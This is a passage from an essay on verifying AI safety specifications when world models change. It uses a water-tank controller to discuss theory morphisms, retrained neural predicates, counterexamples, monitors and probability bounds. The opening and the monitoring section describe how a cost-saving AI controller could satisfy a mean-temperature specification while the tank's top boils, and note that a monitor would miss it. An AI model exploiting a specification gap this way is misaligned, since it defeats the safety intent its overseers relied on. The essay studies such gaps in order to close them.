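The gap is also more likely to matter for an AI controller. Suppose the controller saves money by keeping the valves shut as much as possible. If the specification uses the mean temperature, the controller can keep them shut by heating the top of the tank and leaving the bottom cold. A person running the tank might never produce the 150/40 case, but a good planner would search for it.

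### When a word changes and no sentence does

Sometimes the translation has no definition to question. Suppose the old tank's only thermometer was at the top, and a technician moves it to the bottom. The vocabulary, W and φ stay the same, and the natural translation sends every symbol to itself. Every obligation is trivial, and the identity translation is its own retraction. The two theories are equivalent by the strictest standard, yet φ now allows both valves to stay shut while the water at the top of the tank boils.

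When A and B were primitive symbols, the checks could not detect the change from *commanded open* to *measured open* for the same reason. Their only inputs are two texts and a translation, so if none of these changes, the result can't change, whatever has happened to the tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want. At level 4, a specification is written in logic but uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. For example, a household robot's specification might require it to move slowly whenever a person is near, and a neural network would detect when someone is near. If the developers retrain that network, the requirement changes even though its text stays the same, and such changes could become routine for AI systems.

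They can make this change visible by treating the network as a definition instead of a primitive symbol. The old specification then defines Near by the old network, and translating Near to the new network produces a definition obligation:

for every input x that the world model allows, the old network accepts x ↔ the new network accepts x.

This will usually fail, and a verifier may be able to find an image on which the networks disagree. The developers must then decide which network was right, since retraining was presumably meant to change some answers.

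### What else engineers can do

One reply is to write more axioms, since a single axiom connecting temp to something else can distinguish the two definitions. Suppose the old world model also had an axiom that a steam detector goes off exactly when temp is above 100, and the new model has an axiom that the detector goes off exactly when either end is above 100. The translated axiom is then provable if temp is the larger reading but not if it is the mean, because when the two ends read 150 and 40, the detector goes off even though the mean is 95.

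It separates them only as long as the word for the detector keeps its meaning. Somebody can move the steam detector too, and an axiom about the detector's position would introduce more words whose meanings could change. No number of axioms can determine which physical instrument a symbol refers to, since two instruments with the same pattern of readings make the same sentences true. Each added axiom is also an assumption that may be false.

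The engineers can also prove consequences they believe should hold. Two examples are "if both ends are above 100, a valve is open" and "heating either end never removes the need for an open valve". Each rules out the formula that uses twice the top minus the bottom, but the mean satisfies both. "If the top is above 100, a valve is open" would exclude the mean, but an engineer who has just chosen the mean is unlikely to consider it an intended consequence. Roggenbach and Schröder point out that the "intended" class of models has no formal meaning, so one can only approximate a proof that a specification is correct in this sense.

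People are often better at judging cases than sentences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate examples on which two candidate specifications differ. If one specification uses the larger of two readings and the other uses their mean, a solver only has to find two numbers whose maximum is above 100 and whose mean is not. The engineers can then consider a tank that reads 150 at the top and 40 at the bottom and say whether a valve should be open. Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

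I think this is the most useful of the replies, but a finite list of cases rules out only some of the wrong answers. Suppose the engineers decide that all three tanks in the table need an open valve. Of the four formulas, only the larger reading matches their decision. But a fifth formula, three-quarters of the hotter reading plus a quarter of the cooler one, gives 122.5, 112.5 and 125, so it matches too. For a tank at 110 on top and 60 at the bottom, it gives 97.5, and the valves may stay shut. Reviewers can also misjudge a case, and an AI system's specification may involve situations that are much harder to picture than a hot tank.

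*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Morphism and conservativity checks belong to verification. They compare one formal text with another, so engineers still have to validate the result against what people need.

After deployment, a monitor can compare observations with the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest switching to a trustworthy backup system if the world model is inaccurate, because turning off a controller can be dangerous, as in a moving car. Monitoring protects against false axioms in W′, such as the claim that the top and bottom never differ by 20 degrees, but much less against a bad φ′. A tank at 150 and 40 with both valves shut violates neither W′ nor the φ′ based on the mean, so the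 monitor would not flag it.

### A new world model that contradicts the old one

So far W has remained true. Now suppose the engineers discover that both valves can be open at once, for example because one can jam.

The tank drains through a pipe that can take 10 litres a second. The old world model included these facts about flow:

- flowA and flowB are each between 0 and 10.
- A valve that is shut has a flow of 0.
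- The total outflow, out, is flowA + flowB.

Together with W, they imply that out never exceeds 10, because at most one of the two flows is above 0. Nobody wrote this bound into φ, since it was already a theorem.

The new world model keeps the facts about flow and drops W. The engineers copy φ exactly, so its proof obligation is trivial. With both valves fully open, the outflow is 20 and the pipe overflows, but a reviewer who looks only at the safety specification will find nothing wrong.

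Under the translation that leaves every symbol alone, the obligation for W fails, and no cleverer treatment of the valves will help. The old theory proves that out is at most 10, while the new theory has a model in which it reaches 20. So no theory morphism can keep out, the times and the numbers as they are, whatever it does with A and B. A morphism does exist if the engineers are willing to change what out means:

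| Old symbol | Translation |
|---|---|
| A | A or B is open |
| B | A valve that never opens |
| flowA | The larger of the two flows |
| flowB | 0 |
| out | The larger of the two flows |

Every old axiom, including W, now holds in translation, and "out is at most 10" is provable again. However, the translated statement is about the larger flow, so proving it does not protect the pipe.

Keeping W as an axiom beside a record of both valves open would be worse, because an inconsistent theory meets every obligation.

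The engineers can instead drop W and translate the rest. φ and the facts about flow do have a theory morphism into the new theory. To see what they lost by dropping W, they can eliminate the valves and their separate flows from each theory. The old theory then reduces to 0 ≤ out ≤ 10, and the new one to 0 ≤ out ≤ 20. If the outflow matters, they have to add "out is at most 10" to φ′.

This turns a fact about the environment into a requirement on the system. A controller could meet it by limiting each valve to 5 litres a second whenever both are open. If a jammed valve can't be limited, no controller can guarantee the bound, and the tank needs a wider pipe. The proof obligations show where the old argument fails, but the engineers have to choose between these repairs.

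Losing the theorem is the right result, since the old proof depended on something false. Such losses will be common if people follow the advice to make world models cautious. A cautious model allows more to happen, so it proves less, and W′ will often fail to prove the translation of W. Old proofs then need to be rechecked. If φ′ fails to imply σ(φ), however, the requirement itself has become weaker. Engineers can reduce the loss of theorems by listing the consequences of W that matter for safety and adding them to φ before they revise anything.

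### Carrying over a probability

Many certificates for AI systems will bound the probability of failure rather than rule it out. Suppose the old certificate shows that a run of the tank violates φ with probability at most 0.001. What bound holds in the new world model?

Let P be the probability distribution over complete runs that the old model and controller produce. The new model gives a distribution P′ over runs with the readings top and bot. Replacing both readings with temp translates each new run into the old vocabulary. If each run keeps its probability, this gives a *projected* distribution Q that we can compare directly with P.

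The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E.

Suppose this distance is at most 0.004. Let F be the event that a run violates φ. Then

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + |Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005.

By the satisfaction condition, a new run violates σ(φ) exactly when its projection violates φ. The probability of violating σ(φ) under P′ is therefore Q(F), which is at most 0.005. If φ′ follows from σ(φ) and W′, the probability of violating φ′ is also at most 0.005.

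One can't improve this bound without knowing more. If P fails with probability exactly 0.001, a Q that moves another 0.004 of probability from safe runs to failures is within the permitted distance and fails with probability 0.005. The method is poor at protecting very small bounds. If the old bound is one in a million, a distance of 0.004 allows a failure probability of just over 0.004. A bound on the ratio of probabilities would protect small bounds better. If no event is more than 1.1 times as likely under Q as under P, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.0011.

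The derivation assumes that the distance covers whole runs. Comparing the distribution of temperatures at each moment isn't enough, even if the distribution of valve positions is compared separately too. Two models can agree on how often the tank is hot and how often a valve is open, even if the valve opens on time in one and too late in the other.

A distance of 0.004 per *step* gives a much weaker guarantee. If the two models' predictions for the next step differ by at most ε after every possible history, we can pair their runs so that they stay identical for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.004 and 100 steps, this is about 0.67, so the distance between complete runs may be as large as 0.33. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for the gap between a world model and reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably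 satisfies its specification in the model should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The bound of 0.005 applies only to the new model, so any error in that model adds to it.

Some definitions of total variation don't halve the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, which gives twice the number used here. A distance of 0.004 on that scale would give a bound of 0.003.

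In its call, ARIA asks for a guarantee that the risk of harm stays below the limit under every model in a class of probabilistic models. The argument still works if each projected new distribution lies within 0.004 of *some* old one. The old one gives failure a probability of at most 0.001, so the new one gives it at most 0.005. Old distributions don't all need a new counterpart, because the guarantee only has to cover the new ones.

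The call suggests a different measure for approximation, the *Kantorovich distance*, which is how far outcomes must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It suits physical quantities, but it doesn't transfer a bound at a sharp threshold. Suppose both valves are shut, the old model puts the temperature at exactly 100, and the new one puts it at 100.1. The distance is only 0.1 degrees, but the probability of violating φ goes from 0 to 1. To use this measure, the engineers need a margin, such as an old certificate that already requires an open valve above 95.

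None of these calculations depends on temp being the larger reading. If temp were the mean of the two readings, the engineers could derive the same bound of 0.005, and a run in which the top reached 150 and the bottom stayed at 40, with both valves shut, would count as a success.
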